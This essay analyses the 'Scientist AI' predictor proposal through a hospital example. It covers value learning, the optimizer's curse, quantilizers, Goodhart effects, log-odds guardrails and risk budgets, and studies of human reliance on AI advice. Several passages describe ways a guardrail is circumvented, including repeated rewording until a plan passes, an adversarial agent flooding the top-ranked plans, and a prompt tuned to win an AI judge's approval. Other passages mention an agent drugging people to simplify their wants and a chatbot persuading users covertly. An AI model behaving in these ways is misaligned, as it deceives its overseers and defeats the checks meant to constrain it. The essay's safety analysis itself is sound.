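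The Scientist AI's design is cautious about moral claims. Its training data record a contested moral claim as something that somebody said, in the form "A said 'torture is wrong'". Everyone can agree that A said it, including non-cognitivists, philosophers who hold that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. The designers can therefore build the dataset without deciding whether moral claims can be true or false. But their accuracy argument covers only statements that are definitely true or false. Even if moral claims are among these, Bengio and colleagues say the system has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth", and that human scientists have none either.

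Bayes' rule shows why more data might not help. Let M₁ and M₂ be two rival moral views and D the dataset. Then

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

If upbringing and evolution fully explain what people say about right and wrong, people would have said the same things whichever view was correct. The first ratio on the right is then 1, and the data do not change the prior odds. Bengio and colleagues mention a prior that favours short descriptions as one possibility. If each extra bit of length halves a view's prior probability, a view that takes 20 more bits to state starts out about a million times less likely. "Maximise pleasure" is much shorter than most people's morality, but that is a poor reason to believe it. A moral realist could object that moral facts help to explain what people say, such as why so many came to condemn slavery. The data would then provide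 some evidence about which view is correct, though it is hard to say how much.

The predictor is trained to assign a probability to the truth of each recorded claim, but Bengio and colleagues exclude "Red is the best color" because it expresses a preference. Whoever sorts the data has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is more like a factual claim about a drug or the remark about red. If they class it with the drug claim, the predictor will assign it a probability, and nobody will ever be able to check that probability against an outcome.

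### Judging after reflection

One response is to stop asking what is right and define "good" by what people would endorse after reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Instead of listing values, one describes a procedure for finding them. Paul Christiano's short definition, in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, gives each possible world w the utility

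U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after idealized reflection.

A powerful AI should then choose the action with the highest expected U.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal exactly. The proposal is roughly to model a particular person from records of how they respond to what they see, imagine the model in a setting with enormous computing power and plenty of time, and adopt whatever values it eventually settles on. This defers the philosophical questions until someone has time to work through them properly. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution to AI control, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

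Christiano was writing a goal for an agent, but a predictor only needs a question. The hospital could ask for the probability that its board would prefer plan A to plan B after a month with the full trial data and interviews with forty patients. The predictor could estimate this without trying to make either answer true.

The main objection is that nobody can say which kind of reflection counts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It cannot explain why to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. By assumption, he would agree with it if he went through the same process, but he might agree because he had learned something important or because the process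 had ruined his judgment. On the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about value to settle which, because the outcome of reflection is supposed to define what is valuable.

Commenters on the later version of Christiano's proposal pointed out that people can already describe ways idealized reflection might go wrong, such as social pressure within the group doing the reflecting. They argued that if people would reject the result in those cases, it can't be what people mean by their values.

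A partial reply is to keep the reflection modest. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report that Christiano co-wrote, sketches a version in which people pass the decision along a chain of delegates instead of handing it directly to a being nobody understands. Small changes could still add up along a long chain. The hospital can keep the reflection even more modest by asking what the board would choose after each of several short procedures, such as a month alone with the data, a week among patients and a debate with critics. If the board would choose plan A after each one, it needn't decide which procedure is ideal. If the answers differ, the board at least learns what its choice depends on. This is close to Carlsmith's conclusion that people can decide how much authority to give their hypothetical selves.

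Forecasts of reflection are hard to check because most of the reflection never takes place. The hospital could test some of them, for example by paying a random panel of patients to spend a week on the question and comparing the result with the forecast. That would also keep real people involved. In the forum discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, one contributor argues that people should decide when and how AI takes part in moral deliberation, rather than leaving this to competitive pressure.

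### What people's values refer to

Indirect normativity assumes that the person's reflections and the system's predictions are about the same world. John Wentworth questions this in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. He observes that people mostly care about things they infer and never see directly. A patient's relatives, for example, want the patient to be free of pain, not just to look comfortable. People may also care about strangers they will never meet. In Wentworth's model, a person's utility is a function of latent variables, the unobserved quantities in that person's picture of the world. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those quantities correspond to in the real world or in an AI's model of it.

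Wentworth imagines an AI that learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, so the AI may conclude that they prefer genocides to go unreported. A hospital could make the same mistake by asking the predictor how highly its board will rate each ward's annual report. The predictor would forecast the highest rating for a ward whose complications appear only after patients have gone home. Abram Demski's follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, warns that even a perfect model of human judgment would not solve this problem, because the options that look best to people may not be the best ones. The hospital can do better by asking about the complications themselves, if the predictor reports what is true rather than what an expert would believe.

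That remedy works only if the thing people care about exists. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. A more realistic case comes from medicine. The family of an unresponsive patient wants the patient not to suffer. If brain science eventually replaced the concept of suffering with several processes that can occur separately, the family's wish would not determine which of them mattered.

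A reader of the essay objected that a very capable AI will understand English, including what a wiser version of the speaker would want the words to refer to. Wentworth replied that understanding is not enough. Suppose an AI learns to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still provide a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

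This reply is much less convincing when applied to a predictor, which isn't trying to earn button presses and only has to understand the question. Another reader's answer applies better. An AI's concept of a generator might cover only what matters for producing power efficiently, while the person's concept includes ordinary safety. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to keep the meaning of each statement stable, and they want the predictor to be uncertain where there are too few of these. That seems a fair answer for "pneumonia", which doctors can test for in several ways, but it is much weaker for suffering in a patient who cannot respond.

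Better understanding won't help where a concept has no counterpart at all. Demski suggests that people's own standards for revising their concepts should decide these cases, since people have had plenty of practice. Doctors, for example, once explained illness by an imbalance of humours, and they still cared about their patients' health after they gave up the theory. The predictor could forecast how people would revise a concept, but people would still have to revise it themselves.

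### When the principal's values move

Demski and Garrabrant describe a toddler who will seem to want almost anything if the helper picks the right questions. This makes the toddler's values harder to learn than the fixed values considered so far. In MIRI's account, the two play a cooperative game in which the helper must work out what the toddler wants while already acting on it. The toddler can't supervise the helper, because the helper is useful only if it is more capable than the toddler.

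Adults are steadier than toddlers, but groups of adults can be surprisingly similar. Suppose a hospital board has three members who rank three plans as follows:

- the doctor prefers A to B and B to C
- the accountant prefers B to C and C to A
- the patients' representative prefers C to A and A to B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the chair first asks the board to choose between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with C and A makes B the final winner. A predictor could forecast every vote correctly, and there would still be no plan that a majority prefers to both of the others. Whoever ordered the questions would decide the outcome, and in the Scientist AI that could be the person who wrote the scaffold.

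Asking a predictor questions can also change what people want. Demski and Garrabrant worry that an agent might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug, because they would then be easy to satisfy. Consequence-invariant training should leave the predictor with no such motive. But its answers can still change people's values in ways nobody intended, like the gradual drift towards prioritising survival in a hospital with poor forecasts of comfort.

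True information can be enough to change what people value. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. It looks like brainwashing to someone who hasn't read it, but those who have think it offers a better view of life. Accurate forecasts of what each patient costs might similarly make a ward's staff less altruistic. The opposite effect is just as possible, since accurate figures on how lonely patients are could make doctors care about loneliness for the first time.

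Forecasts about values can also be self-fulfilling, as a forecast of a bank's failure can. Suppose a board asks how likely it is to approve of routinely sedating confused patients in five years. A published forecast of 20% might keep the practice disreputable, while a forecast of 80% might make it seem inevitable. If the scaffold's rule is to release the forecast with the lower predicted probability of H, and H doesn't cover changes in the board's values, the rule will determine what the board comes to value without taking those values into account.

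The board itself is badly placed to notice the change, since it would judge it by its new values. For the guardrail, the predictor already compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so if someone asked, it could also estimate how much the board's priorities would differ between the two. The estimate would not show whether the difference was corruption or learning, because that depends on what is right.

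People who don't use the predictor, such as patients' representatives or a neighbouring hospital that has never adopted it, are in a better position to judge. They need something to compare, which the board can easily provide. Before adopting the predictor, the board could write down how it would decide twenty hard cases and why. Five years later, it could decide the same cases again without looking at the old answers, and let the outsiders read both sets.

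## What goes wrong when plans are chosen or approved by predicted score?

Suppose the hospital board has decided what it values and expressed it as a numerical score for outcomes. A scaffold generates treatment plans, the predictor estimates each plan's score, and the hospital adopts the plan with the highest estimate. This search optimizes for the predicted score, even though the predictor isn't trying to raise it. The search will find good plans, but also plans that the predictor overrates.

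### The optimizer's curse

Take 100 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.414. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about

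2.51 × 1.414 ≈ 3.55.

True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of any score is true value and half is error. The highest-scoring plan is therefore worth only about 1.77. Errors average zero over all the plans, so the shortfall comes entirely from picking the plan with the highest score.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum essay, quotes figures for options of equal true value. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and about two with 30.

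Auctions show the same effect, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases in Alaska, where the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. The winners may have known something their rivals did not, so the gap doesn't prove that they overpaid. Classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the average winning bid was $10.01, are cleaner evidence.

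### What calibration removes

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior before choosing. In the example, a plan with score s has a posterior mean of s/2, so the winner's estimate falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which is its average true value. This works however many plans the scaffold searches. A posterior mean is the average true value given all the evidence, and the choice of winner depends only on that evidence, so learning which plan won gives no further reason to lower its estimate.

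Halving every score removes the disappointment but doesn't improve the choice, because the ranking stays the same. The best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51 on average, so the hospital still loses about 0.73 by adopting the plan with the highest score. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this loss regret and distinguish it from error in the estimate of the winner's value. In their simulations of experiments that compare treatments, no single correction was best for every purpose, and uncorrected averages did well when the only aim was to pick the right treatment.

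Allowing for noise does change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on the forum essay describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is reliable and reads 50. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 either way, and the highest reads 60. Someone who allowed for the noise would choose the box labelled 50. MIRI gives a more extreme case, in which a score is the true value plus or minus 10 with equal probability. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a plan that scores 11 is almost certainly worth 1, while a plan that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2.

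The posterior that the Scientist AI's predictor is meant to match already accounts for the evidence in this way. But the network only approximates that posterior, so a search for the highest score also favors plans whose scores are too high because of approximation error. Suppose the posterior's estimates for 100 plans have a standard deviation of 1 and the network's errors have one of 0.2. The winning plan's estimated value would then average 2.56 under the network and 2.46 under the posterior. The difference is small, provided the errors are this small and behave the same way for every plan.

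The posterior can also be wrong about the world. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian estimates fully remove this kind of disappointment. The claim assumes that the prior is correct, or at least that one of its hypotheses is true. Demski proposed also requiring calibration, meaning that nobody should be able to improve the estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down according to their size.

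In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that a Bayesian correction reduced the bias that comes from selecting on results in experiments at Meta. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) noted that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when people select this way.

### Rare disasters at the top of the list

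Calibration on typical plans says little about the plans that win a search. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is disastrous, and that these plans also score highest, perhaps because they promise the largest benefits through a mechanism the predictor misunderstands. A search through N plans finds at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.999ᴺ.

That is about 10% for 100 plans and more than 99.9% for 10,000. Whenever the search finds one, the hospital adopts it.

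The predictor could still look excellent. If it gave every plan a 0.1% chance of disaster, it would be perfectly calibrated on plans drawn at random. A record of 152 typical plans, the number the hospital's checker needed earlier, would have an 86% chance of containing no disaster. The checker should therefore keep a separate record for plans chosen by a search, even though that record will grow much more slowly.

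A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that even a close link between score and quality can mislead in this way. A system produces three outputs:

| Output | How often it appears | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between acceptability and score is about 0.88 when outputs are weighted by how often they appear. But anyone who always picks the output with the highest score gets C, the worst of the three.

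Searching more plans also brings diminishing returns. In the running example, the best of ten ordinary plans is worth 1.09 on average and the best of 100 is worth 1.77, while the chance of disaster rises from 1% to nearly 10%. If the harm from a disaster is more than about 6 on the same scale, the hospital does better on average by searching ten plans than by searching 100. If the harm is more than about 120, picking a single plan at random is better still.

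Bengio and colleagues aim for a predictor that is rarely overconfident. For example, it should rarely assign a statement a probability above 99% when the posterior probability is below 98%. They argue that, on the queries people actually ask, the share of overconfident answers should shrink towards zero with more training, but they acknowledge that some may remain after any finite amount of training. An average of one overconfident answer in 10,000 would be very good, but a scaffold that ranks 10,000 plans may pick that one. A search through N plans is safe from overconfident answers only if their share is well below one in N.

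*AISC team report*, on milder forms of optimization, gives another reason to expect problems with the top-scoring plan: finding the best action usually means moving away from the region where designers have plenty of data about true value. Estimates outside that region depend heavily on the prior. A plan that beats 9,999 others is likely to be unusual, and the hospital will have few similar cases to learn from.

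### Searching less hard

One response is for the scaffold to pick at random from the best 1% of plans instead of taking the top one. Among 10,000 plans, about ten will be disasters, and by assumption they all score near the top. Picking at random from the best 100 lowers the chance of disaster from near certainty to about 10%.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, called a system that chooses in this way a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example of the danger quantilizers are meant to avoid: a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

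The general guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Let P(x) be the probability of plan x under some trusted way of generating plans, and let e(x) ≥ 0 be the amount by which the score overrates it. In the example, e is 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else. Let c be the average of e over plans generated in the trusted way, here 0.001. The quantilizer discards all but the top fraction f of plans and draws from the rest in the original proportions, so each plan's probability becomes either 0 or P(x)/f. The expected error is then

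Σ (P(x)/f) × e(x), summed over the plans kept, ≤ (1/f) × Σ P(x) e(x), summed over all plans, = c/f.

With c = 0.001 and f = 0.01, the bound is 0.1, which matches the 10% found by counting. The example reaches the bound because every disaster lies in the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. A hospital that will accept a risk r should set f = c/r. For a 1% risk, it would draw from the top 10%.

Similarly, taking the best of N plans can raise any plan's probability by at most a factor of N, so the expected error is at most N × c. The table compares the methods in the running example.

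| How the hospital chooses | Average value if there is no disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.09 | 1% |
| At random from the top 10% of 10,000 | 1.24 | 1% |
| Best of 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% |
| At random from the top 1% of 10,000 | 1.91 | 10% |
| Best of 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% |

The quantilizer gets slightly better plans than a short search at about the same risk, but it needs the predictor to score 10,000 plans instead of ten or 100. A hospital could reasonably decide that the improvement isn't worth the extra scoring and use a short search instead.

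The guarantee depends on c, and MIRI points out that it is unclear how to estimate c or where to get a trusted distribution. Plans that doctors wrote in the past might serve as that distribution, because the hospital knows roughly how often they went badly wrong. But ruling out a disaster rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 plans without a disaster, and plans written by a new AI system have no such history.

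The bound also covers only a single choice. A hospital that accepts a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster if the choices are independent. Lowering f is also tempting. As MIRI describes it, results seem to improve as f shrinks, while the risk grows until a failure that may be sudden. A manager who moves from the top 10% to the top 1% will probably see better outcomes for a while, but with ten times the risk of disaster.

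### The four Goodhart effects in this setting

MIRI calls the optimizer's curse regressional Goodhart. It calls the failure with the rare disasters extremal Goodhart, because the search leaves the range in which the score tracks the goal. The other two kinds, causal and adversarial, can occur even when the predictor's answers are all correct.

Causal Goodhart happens when people raise a measure by a route that doesn't lead to the goal. MIRI's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Suppose 90% of patients who move to a rehabilitation ward within a week recover, mostly because doctors send the strongest patients there. If the scaffold asks how likely a patient is to recover given that they moved early, the predictor correctly answers 90%, and the plan to move everybody looks superb. The scaffold should have asked what would happen if the hospital moved the patient, which is the question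 that the "do" notation expresses. The honest answer to that might be 65%. (The figures are invented.)

People can also raise a score by changing how they describe a plan. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that revising a prompt raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt included vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at its task of finding defects. Planners who learn which phrases raise the predictor's scores could do the same without meaning to.

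In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. A drug company that knows how the hospital ranks plans might publish only the studies that raise its product's score. The Scientist AI would record these as claims by the company, which should help, but it can't learn from studies the company doesn't publish. The scaffold may also take proposals from an AI agent with aims of its own. MIRI argues that even without an outside adversary, a large and varied enough set of options is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies.

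Demski thinks dealing with adversaries seems to require some randomness, which a quantilizer provides. If the scaffold draws at random from the top 1% of 10,000 plans, a single rigged plan has at most a 1% chance of adoption. But an adversary who can submit 100 rigged plans may fill the whole top 1%. The hospital's estimate of c from ordinary plans would then no longer apply, so the scaffold would need to limit how many plans any one source can submit.

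### An experiment on learned scores

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested how often choosing from more answers makes results worse. They used reward models, which are networks trained to score language models' answers. They had 32 answers from each of four language models to each question in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, and could check which were correct. They measured how often the highest-scoring of N answers was correct, for N up to 32, across 65 combinations of a reward model and a task.

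In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the answers with the top eighth of scores included a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and its accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points when it chose among 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. When the researchers used half of the data to set a limit on N, the number of answers to choose from, and tested it on the other half, the limit recovered about 9 points on average in the six combinations.

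This is milder than some accounts suggest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a rise in quality followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Gui and colleagues show mathematically that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. If true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it, then:

- with normally distributed errors, more search keeps helping;
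- with errors from the Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often, quality levels off;
- with still heavier tails, quality eventually falls back to that of a random choice.

If errors are largest for the worst options, picking the option with the highest predicted score can turn out worse than picking at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one such simulation, the scores still ranked pairs of options correctly about 83% of the time.

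The experiment provides little evidence about rare disasters. A pool of 32 answers has only a 3% chance of including something that happens once in 1,000. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool, because a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the pool size N approaches 1/δ. Their reward models were also trained to predict which answers people prefer, while the Scientist AI's predictor would be designed to estimate a posterior. It might make fewer large errors, but nobody has measured them.

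### Approval by threshold

A hospital can avoid ranking altogether and approve any plan that passes a test. The Scientist AI's guardrail does this for each answer. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of the harm event H if the scaffold releases the answer, and p₀ the predicted probability if it withholds it. The guardrail computes the change in log-odds,

Δ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

and withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a limit that people set in advance. Bengio and colleagues say that α should be low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

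A limit in log-odds restricts the proportional increase in risk. With α = 0.01, an answer may raise the odds of harm by about 1%, whatever the starting odds. If the risk is one in a million, the limit allows an increase of about one in 100 million. If the risk is already 10%, it allows an increase of about 0.09 percentage points, which is 90,000 times as much. In absolute terms, the rule is strictest when the initial risk is lowest. It would block an answer that raised a risk from one in a billion to two in a billion. Designers who care about the number of people harmed may want a second limit, on the difference p₁ − p₀.

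A threshold involves less selection than a ranking if the guardrail checks each plan only once, but revising and resubmitting rejected plans adds selection. Suppose a plan really raises the log-odds by 0.03, the limit is 0.01, and the estimate for each new wording has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each attempt has about a 2.3% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 100 rewordings passes is about 90%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a doctor who believes in the plan will keep improving its description. The scaffold could count a reworded plan as another attempt at the old one, and refer it to a person after the third refusal.

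### From one release to a whole deployment

A separate limit, A_safe, caps how much everything the system releases over the whole deployment can raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering. A predictor that exceeds this limit counts as dangerous. The guardrail applies α using the predictor's own estimates, but whether a predictor exceeds A_safe depends on the exact posterior, which nobody can compute.

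Increases that each stay within α can add up to far more than A_safe, as in the earlier case of 500 answers. If 1,000 releases each add just under 0.01 to the log-odds, the total increase is nearly 10, and a risk of one in a million becomes about 2.2%.

The effects compound like this when each answer builds on the ones before it. If the guardrail's context includes the earlier answers, its baseline includes whatever risk they created, so each comparison starts from a slightly higher level than the last. If the 1,000 answers concerned separate hazards, and each added a risk of one in 100 million, the final risk would be only about 11 in a million. The same record of approvals can therefore accompany final risks that differ by a factor of about 2,000.

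Leaving the earlier answers out of the context creates a different problem, because two answers may each be harmless alone but dangerous together, such as two halves of the instructions for making a poison. A guardrail that checks the second half without the first has no basis for blocking it. Bengio and colleagues make the history of past queries an optional part of the context.

They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment within A_safe, and don't derive this from the rule for single answers. Lowering A_safe makes the limit stricter, but it also means that more predictors count as dangerous, which may weaken the theorem's bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous one.

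### Risk budgets

For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe between the releases, once someone has established how the effects of single releases combine. The simplest way is to give every release the same limit, α. If the effects are additive, A_safe is 0.1 and the hospital expects 1,000 releases, then α must be 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. This leaves most of the allowance unused, because most answers will add nothing to the risk, and it blocks a useful answer that adds 0.001.

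An online risk budget subtracts each answer's predicted contribution to risk from what remains. A hospital could then release that useful answer and still have 0.099 left. But the order of the questions now matters. If trivial requests use up the budget by October, the system cannot answer in November, when an epidemic may make its forecasts most valuable. A malicious user could also use up the budget on purpose. The hospital would need to reserve part of the budget for emergencies, or let a named person extend it and take responsibility for the decision.

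Bengio and colleagues leave other schemes to future work, including a limit that changes over time and a budget that resets with each episode. Resetting suits harms confined to one episode, such as bad advice to a single patient. It fails when the harm event depends on how many people are harmed across episodes, as in their example of a chatbot that damages the mental health of many users. A thousand conversations, each within a fresh budget of 0.1, could together add as much as 100 to the log-odds.

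All these schemes depend on very fine estimates. When the risk is one in a million, a limit of 0.0001 in log-odds corresponds to a change in probability of one in 10 billion, and nobody could confirm from recorded outcomes that the predictor gets such small differences right. Random errors would partly cancel over many releases, but errors shared by all the estimates would add up. If the predictor understated every contribution by 0.001, the hidden increase after 1,000 releases would be 1.0 in log-odds, ten times the budget.

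The guardrail makes this worse because it releases the answers whose estimated risk is low, which will include a disproportionate number whose risk it has underestimated. The running total of risk is therefore likely to be too low even if the estimates are unbiased across all queries, for the same reason that the winning plan's score was too high. A hospital could correct for this by adding more than the estimated risk to the total for each released answer, or by having a separate team re-examine a random sample of released answers and adjust the total. The team would have to use evidence that played no part in the original approval.

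## How do people in fact rely on predictions and advice from machines?

The hospital's safeguards depend on people who follow the predictor when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Both labels depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, so a doctor who follows a well-calibrated 99% forecast that happens to fail counts as over-relying, just as someone with total trust in the predictor would. Over many cases, though, the two error rates give a fair idea of whether people can handle the responsibility that passes to them.

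### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that this second result depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. If a predictor has more information than its users, they would usually be in the second situation.

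The same researchers now use AI agents to find and read new studies and update the analysis. By October, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. The new analysis covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models. The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, so it is probably the better guide to a system that only predicts.

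A preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows that people can lose accuracy by rejecting right advice. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected right advice. They could partly tell good advice from bad, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in only 64% of trials, while someone who always followed the AI would have done so in 75%.

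A richer interface, which showed people more, made them more willing to follow advice but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. They followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but caught less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

Several AI advisers can mislead people more than a single adviser does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. A hospital that plans to check its predictor with another AI could face the same problem, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

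### When the machine gives only a number

The closest evidence on a pure predictor comes from experiments in which people see a forecast and can't discuss it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants each made 32 forecasts, first alone and then after seeing advice. Their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from a personal AI, with the rest on their own first guess. A manager who first gave the lung drug a 30% chance, and then saw the predictor's 46%, would on the higher weight settle at

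0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 46% = 40.4%.

The final forecasts were more accurate on average than the first ones. On another measure of advice-taking, participants gave similar weight to advice from the personal AI (0.41) and from a human expert (0.44).

People tend to give a machine's advice more weight when they believe the machine is more accurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked people to look at 160 photographs and estimate the chance that the person shown was over 21. Those who thought the AI was 90% accurate gave its estimates about 0.10 more weight than those who thought it was 60% accurate. People who were more confident in their own judgment gave the AI less weight. These are correlations, but they suggest that how much a hospital relies on a predictor will depend on the predictor's reputation, which may be much better than its test results justify.

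Roughly averaging one's own view with the machine's leads to errors, because the right weight varies from case to case. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when they had valuable knowledge of their own, and too little when they didn't. For example, a doctor who has just examined a patient should sometimes give the examination's findings nearly all the weight, and sometimes nearly none.

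Courts have for years used bare predictions of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, given as scores. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review, participants in one laboratory study changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's in only 7% of cases. In another, the algorithm made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm itself. Real judges often override such recommendations. Some do better than the algorithm, which suggests that they have useful information that the score leaves out. But in one study of sentencing, the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the advice, and it is hard to believe that better information explains all of these departures.

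A predictor can help people by being informative about its own uncertainty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that had the same accuracy, 66%, but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Raising that chance by 10 percentage points improved the joint accuracy of person and AI, relative to the better of the two alone, by about 2 points. This is encouraging for the Scientist AI, whose training is supposed to produce this kind of honest uncertainty.

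People who see only a number therefore seem more likely to give it too little weight than to follow it blindly. But the AI advisers in these experiments were mostly mediocre. People might defer much more to a predictor with a long and excellent record, including on the few questions where it is badly wrong.

### When the machine holds a conversation

Conversational assistants are a poorer model of a predictor because they explain, argue and respond to objections, and they also affect people differently. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Paying for correct answers helped, but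 participants with AI still suspended judgment far less than those without it. When a hospital's predictor declines to answer, staff may likewise be less willing to suspend judgment if they can consult a fluent assistant instead.

Assistants can also be very persuasive when persuasion is the aim. The essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations, in which AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli finds no evidence of similar effects outside such studies.

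*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test of ordinary use so far. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

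Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

The covert effort failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up the policy. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument. But Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even on people who did encounter it. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. People still noticed them, rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, and were less willing to keep using it.

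This suggests that if training accidentally gave a predictor that doesn't try to persuade a slight slant on some policy, and the slant appeared only in passing, it would probably not move many users far. The experiment is much weaker evidence about answers that people ask for. A hospital that asks about the lung drug gets the predictor's answer about that drug every time, and wants to act on it. The 21-point figure also doesn't show how far a bare probability would move anyone, because the chatbot in that conversation was arguing for a side.

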